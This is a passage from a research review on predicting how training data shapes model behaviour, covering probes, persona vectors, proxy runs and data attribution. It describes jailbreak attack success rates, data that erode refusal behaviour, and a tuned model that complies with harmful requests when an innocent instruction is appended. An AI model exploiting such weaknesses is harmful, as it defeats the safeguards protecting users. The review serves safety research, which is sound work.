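Probe scores can help a developer choose training data only if changes in the scores go with changes in what the trained model writes. Some researchers have compared probe scores with outputs across several models and found contradictory results. Others have used activations to rank training examples, then trained models on the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. This is a stronger test of whether activations can guide data selection, and it has given better results, though for very few behaviours.

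### Adding toxic text to pretraining

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to control later. The experiment measured both activations and outputs, so it is close to the decision a developer faces when choosing training data.

Their idea starts from the way models store features. A model may represent a feature such as toxicity as a direction in its activations, which is what a linear probe looks for. Models have more features to represent than their activation vectors have entries, so these directions can't all be perpendicular. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for medical vocabulary, for instance, pushing the activations away from toxicity also disturbs the model's medical writing. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature $P_i$ as its largest overlap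 with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_{P_i} = \max_{j \neq i} |v_{P_i} \cdot v_{P_j}|$$

Here $v_{P_i}$ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 for a direction perpendicular to all the others, and 1 for a direction that coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. If three directions in a plane lie at 0, 20 and 100 degrees, the first two each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17.

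Li and colleagues first tried this on a toy model whose activation vectors had four entries. The model learned artificial sequences from three random processes, which gave it 12 features to fit into four dimensions. When 12 feature directions share four dimensions, at least two must overlap by 0.43 or more. They varied how much data one process contributed and trained the model ten times on each dataset. When that process contributed little, its features were more entangled than the other features, whose entanglement averaged about 0.8. As its share grew, its features' entanglement fell towards that average. By analogy, a language model that has seen almost no toxic text might confuse toxicity with other subjects, though a model this small is weak evidence about real ones.

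The researchers then pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added enough 4chan text to make up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of five percentage points. They trained with two random seeds on each of the six mixtures, and the 12 runs took at most about 2,300 GPU-hours. General ability hardly changed across the mixtures. After equal amounts of training, the models scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

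Li and colleagues used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups that people have rated for toxicity. They trained a linear probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Olmo-1B has 16 heads in each of 24 layers, so each model had 384 probes. They compared a model trained without 4chan data to one trained with 25% 4chan data. Probes were more accurate on average in the model trained on 4chan, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (p = 0.0002). That model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate.

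This interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Attention heads in one model share a seed, a training set and a set of test sentences, so a quirk of one run can raise the accuracy of many heads at once. The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of heads, but a developer needs to know how much it would vary if the models were retrained. In the function-word experiments, the noise between two single runs was about 1.4 points, which is more than the whole difference here. The interval and the p-value also match poorly, since an ordinary test with such a narrow interval would give a p-value far below 0.0002. Li and colleagues had a second seed for both mixtures but report no probe comparison for it.

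### Toxicity after steering and fine-tuning

Without steering, adding up to 20% 4chan data to the training set made the models' output more toxic. Li and colleagues then steered the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of 30 selected attention heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. They tried three strengths, because stronger steering does more damage to the model's other abilities. They measured this damage by the loss on ordinary web text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

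The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. An automatic rater, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
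| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

At each strength of steering, the model trained with 10% toxic data wrote less toxic text than the clean model. But the same strength also damaged it more, so a fair comparison needs settings with similar losses. Clean data with strong steering gave toxicity scores of 19.82 on ToxiGen and 13.33 on Real Toxicity Prompts, at a loss of 2.88. Toxic data with medium steering gave 8.19 and 14.28, at a loss of 2.85. In this comparison, toxic data had a large advantage on ToxiGen and none on Real Toxicity Prompts. With weak steering, where the two models' losses are also close, toxic data helped on both tests, though much more on ToxiGen. Li and colleagues also trained their probes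 on ToxiGen, so the steering may suit that test better.

The evidence for including toxic data is stronger after preference tuning. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.45 and 13.02. Their losses were almost equal, at 2.71 and 2.73. The pattern was the same after supervised fine-tuning, but no mixture improved on the clean model by more than about two points. The researchers do not report how much these results varied between the two seeds, so small differences may be chance.

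They also attacked the models with an automatic search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. On 200 requests, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with toxic data. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other. The gap between the steered models is only 15 requests, and strong steering had damaged the model trained with toxic data much more than the clean one.

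Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training mixture. At higher shares, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The probe comparison covers only 0% and 25%, so it cannot locate this minimum. When Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether a text was toxic, accuracy kept improving as the share of 4chan grew. If probe accuracy did the same, a developer who chose the mixture with the best probes would pick 25% and get a more toxic steered model than at 10%.

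Models with more accurate probes also produced more toxic output before steering and less after it. A developer therefore cannot use the score to judge whether the added data are good without knowing what training will follow. Maini and colleagues met a similar problem when pretraining on only the safest text made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Neither result is a reason to keep dangerous technical knowledge in the data, since the aim there is for the model never to learn it.

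### A correlation that changes sign

Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Probing*, compared probes with outputs in many more models, again for toxicity. They had each model write 25 continuations for each of about 22,000 prompts. To measure behaviour, they scored the toxicity of the most toxic continuation for each prompt from 0 to 1, then averaged these scores over the prompts.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict a toxicity score instead of a yes-or-no label. They measured how strongly a model encoded toxicity by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. Some probes predicted the toxicity of the prompt and others that of the continuation, in each case using activations from either the prompt or the continuation. Probes trained on shuffled labels learned very little.

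The researchers first compared six types of toxicity, such as threats, insults and profanity, averaging over six base models. The models produced more of the types they encoded more strongly, with correlations of up to 0.81. But when the researchers compared models with one another, those that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly wrote less toxic text. The correlation was −0.89 for toxic prompts, using probes that predicted the prompt's toxicity from the continuation. When the probes instead predicted the continuation's toxicity from the prompt, models that encoded it more strongly wrote more toxic text, with a correlation of 0.71.

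So a developer who learns only that a dataset "strengthened the model's representation of toxicity" can't infer whether the output will get better or worse. The comparison between models looks more relevant to choosing data than the comparison between types of toxicity, but it included base and instruction-tuned versions of the same six models, and these formed two separate groups. On toxic prompts, the base models' toxicity ranged from 0.58 to 0.63, while the instruction-tuned versions ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. Anything that instruction tuning changes will therefore correlate strongly with toxicity, whether or not it affects the output. The base models behaved almost the same even though their upper layers encoded toxicity differently.

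Waldis and colleagues also compared three models before and after DPO training to reduce toxicity, which comes closer to testing the effect of a dataset. All three became less toxic. They also encoded the prompt's toxicity less strongly, the opposite of what the comparison between models would predict. Scores on the other toxicity probes fell too, and even the prompt's length became harder to read from the activations. The training had disturbed the activations in general, and a developer who watched only a toxicity probe could have mistaken that disturbance for a specific loss of knowledge about toxicity.

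Behaviour can also change while a probe score barely changes. When the researchers gave instruction-tuned models the same texts with four differently worded instructions, the toxicity of their output varied by up to 0.09 for one model and one type of toxicity. The probe score for the prompt's toxicity changed by about 0.001.

Waldis and colleagues tested whether the encoded information affects the output by skipping one layer at a time in a base version of OLMo, using layers 2 to 10, where probes for toxicity did well. Skipping a layer raised toxicity by 2.0 points on average and by 6.2 points for layer 7. They conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity causes models to write less toxic text. But skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of this information. It also covers only one model.

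### Earlier attempts at prediction

Zhu and Rudzicz had tried to predict a model's later performance from probes before they proposed the state-vector framework with Sahak. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) used probe scores from 25 models to forecast how accurate each model would be after fine-tuning on six GLUE tasks, including judging grammar and sentiment. Seven probing tests on each of 12 layers gave 84 scores per model. The forecast was a weighted sum of some of these scores, with weights fitted by linear regression.

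Three probe scores were enough to predict fine-tuning accuracy with errors 42% to 81% smaller than those of a forecast from random numbers. Fine-tuning a model on all six tasks took around 30 GPU-hours, while probing took 0.7 GPU-hours and 1.3 hours on a CPU.

However, only five of the 25 models were originals, each from a different family. Zhu and colleagues made the other 20 by training four of the originals on scrambled Wikipedia text for up to 6,000 steps, which damaged them to different degrees. Predicting that a badly damaged model will do worse is easier than predicting the effect of adding one more ordinary dataset. The researchers also tried all 95,284 combinations of three scores and reported the best for each task, so part of the best combinations' success was probably luck.

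The choice of scores was unstable too. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the search with 400 probing examples per class instead of 1,200, they picked only two of the original 18 scores across the six tasks again for the same task. A developer could not rely on these forecasts to decide which probes to use.

*Baked-in State Probing* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) found a case in which probes did well but the model's predictions did not. It used Alchemy, a small artificial world of beakers of coloured liquid. A text describes what each beaker contains, then gives instructions such as "throw out the orange beaker". To continue the text sensibly, a model has to keep track of the contents, because an instruction to pour from an empty beaker would make no sense.

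Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a language model called BART on texts about beakers and their contents, and a linear probe had identified a beaker's contents correctly 75.0% of the time. Toshniwal and colleagues gave this type of model 100 new cases, each with a list of candidate next sentences. In 48 cases, the model gave the highest probability to a sentence that was possible in the situation described, compared with about 46 expected from choosing at random.

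The researchers conclude that the model had either failed to track the contents or failed to use them. The first explanation is plausible despite the probe's score, because the probe got every beaker right in only 7.6% of cases, and one wrong beaker may be enough to make a sentence impossible. Either way, the probe's 75% accuracy gave almost no indication of whether the model would continue correctly. When the researchers added descriptions of the beakers' contents to the training targets, the model chose a possible sentence 70 or 74 times out of 100, depending on how they added the descriptions.

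### Measuring how far the data would push a model

Some researchers use projections, which measure how far an activation vector extends along a given direction, because a probe's accuracy does not measure how much toxicity there is. Developers can calculate projections for training data before training on it.

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues applied this idea to character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. They called the direction for a trait a persona vector. One common way to find such a direction is to average the activations for answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that don't, as a mass-mean probe does.

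To estimate what a training example would do, the developer compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt anyway. The projection difference is

$$\Delta P = \left(h(x, y_{\text{data}}) - h(x, y_{\text{model}})\right) \cdot v$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $h$ is the average activation over the tokens of an answer, and $v$ is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the vector for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8). If the answer in the dataset has an average activation of (1.0, 2.0), its projection is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If the model's own answer has (0.5, 1.0), its projection is 1.1, so the difference is also 1.1. The average over all the examples gives an estimate for the dataset.

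Subtracting the model's own answer serves the same purpose as measuring an effect against a reference state. Training on a flattering answer may do little to make a model more sycophantic if it would have flattered the user just as much anyway.

Goodfire reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found strong correlations between the projections of training data and later changes in behaviour. The method's main drawback is that the model has to generate an answer to every prompt in the dataset, one token at a time, which takes far more compute than processing an existing answer.

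*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some independent support. It compared training data written in the voice of an evil character with data containing incorrect advice. Training on the evil-character data shifted activations further along a persona vector for evil, and the resulting models expressed the trait more strongly. But the experiments measured this shift by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. They therefore link the vector to behaviour without testing whether it can predict behaviour before training.

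A forecast also assumes that the direction keeps its meaning while the model trains. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested this over a much longer period than a fine-tuning run. Vectors from early pretraining checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the fully post-trained model for all four traits tested. This supports using one vector throughout training, but the evidence comes from a single model.

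### Screening harmless-looking data

Fine-tuning on apparently harmless data can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*DataShield*, 2026) used projection differences to screen instruction data for the examples responsible, then trained models to check the result.

Zhang and colleagues first looked for what changes inside a model when fine-tuning makes it less safe. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in its activations, but those activations had shifted considerably along a direction for compliance. A probe for dangerous requests would therefore have shown little change, although the model had become much less safe. The researchers measured compliance instead.

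They took 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complied and one that refused, and subtracted the average activations for the refusals from those for the compliant answers. They did this at every layer and then picked the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart along the resulting direction $v_l$. Their score for a layer $l$ is

$$\text{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^\top S_l^{\text{inter}} v_l}{v_l^\top (S_l^{\text{inter}} + S_l^{\text{intra}}) v_l}$$

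where $S_l^{\text{inter}}$ describes how far apart the two groups are and $S_l^{\text{intra}}$ describes how much the answers vary within each group. The score is close to 1 if nearly all the variation along the direction comes from the difference between complying and refusing.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated a projection difference for each training example. To save compute, they used the activation at the prompt's last token instead of generating the model's own answer. Ranking 10,000 examples took half an hour on one GPU. One competing method that compares gradients, the directions in which an example would move the model's parameters, took six and a half hours.

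To test the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples at a time from two widely used instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark that each model complied with.

| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Random examples | Highest-ranked | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
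| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 12.75 | 36.75 | 63.75 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 12.75 | 37.00 | 91.00 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 11.00 | 26.25 | 47.00 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 | Dolly | 11.00 | 21.50 | 84.75 | 3.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alpaca | 9.50 | 26.25 | 45.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Dolly | 9.50 | 26.75 | 83.50 | 10.20 |

In every case, the highest-ranked examples did the most harm and the lowest-ranked the least. The order was the same on two other benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ranking helps predict later behaviour, because the researchers made it before any of this training.

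A classifier that uses only the text did much worse at finding safe examples. Zhang and colleagues ranked the same data with Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The 1,000 Dolly examples it ranked most dangerous raised Llama 3's compliance to 82.50%, not far below the 91% for the team's own ranking. But the 1,000 it ranked safest raised compliance to 66.75%, more than a random selection did.

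Developers rarely train on only the best or worst tenth of a dataset, so the researchers also tried a more realistic filter. They sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest. For Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, compliance fell from 61.75% without the filter to 32.50% with it. For Llama 3 on Dolly, it fell from 79% to 60%, still far above the original model's 12.75%. Developers can use the ranking to tell which examples are riskier than others, but not how many they must remove to make the dataset safe.

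The table for this last experiment probably contains a copying error. One competing method has the same three figures for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 trained on Dolly, and another method's figures for Llama 3 are identical to those for Qwen 2.5 with no filter. The Dolly comparisons for these two models need checking.

### Length and other explanations

The highest-ranked answers in Dolly were much longer than the lowest-ranked ones. They also came more often from open-ended tasks, such as brainstorming, while the lowest-ranked answers came more often from classification or questions about a supplied passage. One of the riskiest examples was a long personal reflection on parenting, and one of the safest was a short statement that cats do not have wings.

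Zhang and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers teach a model to be more compliant. Length alone could also explain part of the result, because 1,000 long answers give the model more text to learn from than 1,000 short ones. Rao and colleagues mistook an effect of length for an effect of content in their work on emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their ranking with one that sorts answers by length, which needs no activations, but a developer could run that comparison with little compute.

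On DirectHarm4, five of the six models trained on the lowest-ranked examples complied with fewer harmful requests than before fine-tuning, all except Qwen 2.5 trained on Dolly. Those five may have become safer, or less willing or able to give full answers to any request. The published tables report only compliance with harmful requests, so they cannot show whether the models remained useful.

The researchers also report a correlation above 0.9 between projection differences and compliance. They calculated the average projection difference for sets of answers that complied or refused, and a language model rated how compliant the answers were. This correlation shows that the compliance direction detects compliance in text, but only the fine-tuning experiments show that it helps predict what a model will do after training.

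### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

Goodfire's method for finding the data behind a change in behaviour also uses differences between activations, but it starts from a model that has already been trained. The researchers applied it to OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI had tuned with DPO on 378,341 pairs of answers. For each pair, they subtracted the average activation for the rejected answer from the average for the preferred one. For each test prompt, they subtracted the activation for the model's answer before DPO from the activation for its answer afterwards. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two kinds of difference.

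Grouping prompts and training pairs with similar patterns revealed several changes that nobody had specified in advance. Most were trivial, such as putting titles in bold, but one was dangerous. The tuned model refused harmful requests when they appeared alone but complied about 7% of the time when they ended with an innocent instruction, such as a word limit. Ordinary safety tests seldom add such instructions. This partly answers the question Wang and colleagues left open, whether activations can reveal a problem that nobody expected, though a person still had to examine the groups and recognise the danger.

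The researchers then ranked the training pairs by their similarity to this behaviour. Many of the most similar pairs were mislabelled, with the preferred answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. The researchers either removed 30,000 of the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the DPO training from the same starting model. Removing the pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.9%, and swapping the answers lowered it to 1.7%.

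Both results came from 120 test prompts with 100 answers each. Ranking all the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for asking a language model to judge each pair. These figures exclude the cost of retraining, which is why the researchers tested only one behaviour thoroughly. The method suits a developer who wants to remove the source of an existing problem in a model. It does not predict the effect of a dataset the developer has not yet used.

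### Few models and fewer traits

Zhang and colleagues made the clearest successful forecast, which covered one behaviour in three models of similar size. That behaviour was unusually easy to define, because the researchers could collect examples of complying and refusing and use the difference between them directly. Goodfire's retraining test adds evidence on one behaviour in one model. The same approach is much less certain to work for traits such as honesty or a desire for power, which models can express in many ways.

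*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested more traits. The researchers fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on data for a different trait, and measured each copy's average shift in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarity, even for traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. Much of this similarity came from a component that all the models shared, whatever their training data, and that made up about half the length of each shift.

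A developer who measures how far fine-tuning moves a model along some direction should therefore compare that model with one fine-tuned on ordinary data. Otherwise the general effect of fine-tuning may look like an effect of the dataset. Even after the researchers removed the part of the shift that the fine-tuned models shared, traits that were opposites in the models' behaviour were no more opposed in their activations than random pairs (p = 0.68). Groups of traits with similar activation shifts only partly matched the groups with similar behaviour. Neutral prompts may give a trait little chance to appear, so activations on more relevant prompts might match behaviour better. On this evidence, a developer cannot infer from similar activation shifts that two datasets will produce models that behave alike.

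## Other ways to estimate a dataset's effect

Developers can also estimate what a dataset does to a model without looking at activations. They can train small models on the data, use gradients to estimate each document's contribution, experiment with artificial sequences, or train the full model and test its answers. Small training runs have the best record of picking the better of two datasets, but researchers have checked this mostly for general ability and hardly at all for safety.

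### Ranking datasets with small models

A developer who relies on proxy runs trains a small model on each candidate dataset and assumes the best dataset for the small model will also be best for the large one. Checking this assumption requires training the large model on every candidate too. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues did this for 25 pretraining datasets, including well-known web collections and versions with different filters or some sources removed. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. The experiments took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

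The measure, decision accuracy, is the share of dataset pairs in which the same dataset scores higher with small models as with large ones. Guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters reached about 80%, based on average scores across ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Such a run uses about 2% as much compute as the full one, because the models are smaller and trained on proportionally less text. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the small-model results favored the wrong dataset in about 60.

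Magnusson and colleagues also tried fitting a curve to results from small models of several sizes and extending it to the large model. In principle, this could show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which results from a single size cannot show. None of the eight versions they tried led to better decisions than using a single size with the same compute.

How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. They could predict it on ARC Easy, a test of school science, with about 100,000 times less compute than on some other tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the predictions were little better than guessing until the runs used full-size models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) explains part of this difference. It divides the spread of scores between datasets by the variation between a model's last few checkpoints, and this ratio correlated at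 0.79 with decision accuracy. A developer could calculate the same ratio for a safety test before using it to compare small models.

Accuracy can also hide a small model's progress. A model may still choose a wrong answer even though the probability it gives to the right one has risen from 10% to 30%. When Magnusson and colleagues used this probability instead of accuracy, they could predict more than 80% of decisions on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the full compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran small models on worked solutions by experts and recorded measures such as how highly each model ranked the expert's next token. On the DataDecide models, these measures ranked the datasets as well as ordinary testing that used roughly 10,000 times more compute.

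### When small runs mislead

A small change in the training settings can reverse a ranking of datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web dataset with a version that had fewer repeated passages. The original did better at one learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the parameters), but the version with fewer repeats did better at a slightly higher one.

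They explain this with a single training step. The change in test loss is approximately

$$\Delta\ell \approx -a\eta + b\eta^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ measures how well the step's direction suits the test data, and $b$ reflects how sharply the loss curves. Suppose one dataset has $a = 2$ and $b = 10$, and another has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the changes are −0.019 and −0.0148, so the first dataset is better. At 0.1, they are −0.10 and −0.13, so the second is.

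Development teams normally tune the learning rate for the dataset they have chosen, so if they compare datasets using small runs at one fixed rate, they may reject one that would have been best after tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large model separately for each. When the small models used standard learning rates, their rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the large model's. The correlation rose above 0.92 when the small models used rates below 0.0001. Wang and colleagues recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual for small runs. DataDecide did not tune its large models for each dataset, so its 80% figure may not hold for a team that does.

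Repetition can also make small test runs misleading. Suppose a developer has 120 million tokens of excellent text and wants it to make up a quarter of a run of 4.8 billion tokens, so the model will see it ten times. In a test run one-sixteenth as long with the same mixture, the model won't get through the text even once, so the test shows the benefit of the text without the harm of repeating it. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) solved this by cutting the excellent text to one-sixteenth as well, which keeps the number of repetitions at ten.

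For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a collection of good Wikipedia articles, the ordinary short run missed the best mixture by 85 percentage points, while the run with matched repetition missed it by 10. But for a model with 30 million parameters, matching the repetition raised the error from 25 points to 55.

The best mixture also depends on the model's size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models did best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a mixture adjusted for a model with 700 million parameters beat the one that had been best at 200 million. There is little agreement on how small a proxy model can be. According to *Olmix* (2026), existing methods use proxies with anywhere from 1 million to 400 million parameters, and the code for one model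 described as having 1 million parameters builds one with about 15 million. *Olmix* also reports that the number of runs needed to find a good mixture grows in proportion to the number of data sources. The number grows much faster in Sahak and colleagues' design, which needs a separate mixture for every pair of sources.

None of the ten benchmarks behind the 80% figure tests safety. A model with 150 million parameters can't carry out most dangerous tasks, and none of these studies tested whether such a model could have predicted that training GPT-4o on insecure code would make it praise Nazis. Proxy runs therefore provide good evidence about whether a dataset will damage general ability, but much weaker evidence about whether it is safe.

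### Influence functions

While proxy runs compare whole datasets, training-data attribution estimates how much individual documents contributed to a particular behavior of a trained model. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changed, but this takes one training run per document. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains how influence functions instead estimate how the model would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training.

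Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training document, $z'$ is the output to explain, and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how much the loss would change with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive result means removing $z$ would make the model worse at predicting $z'$.

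For example, a model might predict numbers with a single parameter, $\theta$. Its loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, so its gradient is $\theta - x$ and its Hessian is 1. After training on 1, 2 and 6, $\theta$ is their average, 3. The gradient is then 3 − 4 = −1 for the test number 4 and 3 − 6 = −3 for the training number 6. Because the Hessian is 1, the influence of 6 is the product of these gradients, (−1) × (−3) = 3. Each number is a third of the training data, so removing 6 should raise the test loss by about 3/3 = 1.

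| Number removed | Influence | Predicted change in test loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| 6 | +3 | +1.00 | +2.63 |

The predictions have the right signs and the right order, but they greatly underestimate the effect of removing 6. The formula assumes that the model hardly changes, whereas removing 6 halves the parameter.

A language model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simplest approximation leaves out the Hessian and compares only gradients. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. Even a perfect calculation covers only one document at a time, so ten documents that contain the same fact could each have an influence near zero, although together they are the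 model's only source for it.

### Datamodels

A datamodel predicts the loss of a model trained on any chosen subset of the data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, use the linear kind, which gives each training example a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the examples in the subset:

$$\hat{f}_z(D) = \sum_{i \in D} \tau(z)_i$$

where $D$ is the subset, $z$ is a test example, and $\tau(z)_i$ is the weight of training example $i$. If examples A, B and C have weights of −0.4, −0.1 and +0.2, the prediction for training on A and C is −0.2, and for A and B it is −0.5. Lower loss is better, so the datamodel recommends leaving out C.

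Researchers can find the weights by training many models on random subsets and fitting the sum to their losses, or estimate them from gradients to save compute. A linear datamodel is Sahak and colleagues' regression without the interaction term, so it cannot represent a case like COLA and SST2, where one dataset largely prevented the damage done by the other.

To check a datamodel, researchers train new models on random subsets and compare the predicted order of their losses with the actual order. Suppose the datamodel ranks four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and retraining ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The rank correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, is then 0.8. Scores are much lower in practice, and the highest that Khaddaj and colleagues measured on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was about 0.21. They attribute this partly to the estimation methods and partly to randomness in retraining,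 which no method could predict. Datamodel weights estimated from models 1,000 times smaller scored almost as high, at 0.19.

Weak predictions may be good enough for choosing data, since errors on individual examples can average out over a large selection. Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels to select pretraining text for a language model with 760 million parameters, and the model did much better on two tests than one trained on a random selection.

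### Whether attribution finds the right documents

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models. They first established which documents mattered by removing every sentence with a certain property from the training data and training a second model on the rest. One property was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. The model trained on all the data chose the correct sentence 86% of the time, while the model trained on the filtered data did so 54% of the time, close to chance, so the removed sentences had taught the first model this rule.

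They then looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence on each correct answer. The share of these sentences that contained the grammatical property being tested was up to 86% for one property, up to 51% for two others, and only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Many of the remaining sentences were still related, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". BM25, a keyword search that uses no model, found sentences with reflexives 100% of the time but did worse than the best influence method on most other properties.

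Facts were harder to trace, and at most 35% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Removing the supporting sentences from a model's Wikipedia training data lowered its score only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so most facts may not depend on a small set of documents. The results come from one seed per model.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, which the model could not have learned elsewhere. TRAK, a popular method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact appeared in 50. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced this to almost zero, while keyword search continued to work well.

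Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way the methods weight tokens. The usual loss multiplies each token's gradient by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If a model has learned a fact so well that $p$ is 0.99, the token that states the fact keeps only a hundredth of its weight. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Removing the factor also helped on an outside benchmark, where the researchers checked the results by retraining.

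Other studies that tested attribution methods by retraining models have had mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest, and trained again. The models repeated the false facts less often when attribution had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

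*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to a developer's decision. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find the sources of toxic output in a small language model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores partly reflected common words that appear in both toxic and harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised about 2% of tokens instead of removing documents, toxicity fell to between a tenth and a quarter of its original level. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has compared this method with a simple token classifier, such as Rathi and Radford's, at the same total compute.

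Matlin and colleagues also warn that a document's past influence is a poor guide to its future value. The examples from which a model learned algebra may have been highly influential, but more of them will add little once the model knows algebra. Attribution is therefore better suited to explaining a problem in a trained model than to judging a new dataset. Results can also depend on the attribution method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer can guard against this by naming the method before looking at the results.

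### Synthetic data probes

*Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance* (Wang, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying training data with artificial sequences. In this paper, a data probe is a set of sequences from a random process whose probabilities the researcher knows exactly. It is not a classifier and does not read a model's activations. The researcher can change one property of the process, such as how predictable it is, train a model on the new sequences and measure the effect. Real text doesn't allow this, because changing one property usually changes others, and nobody knows the text's true probabilities.

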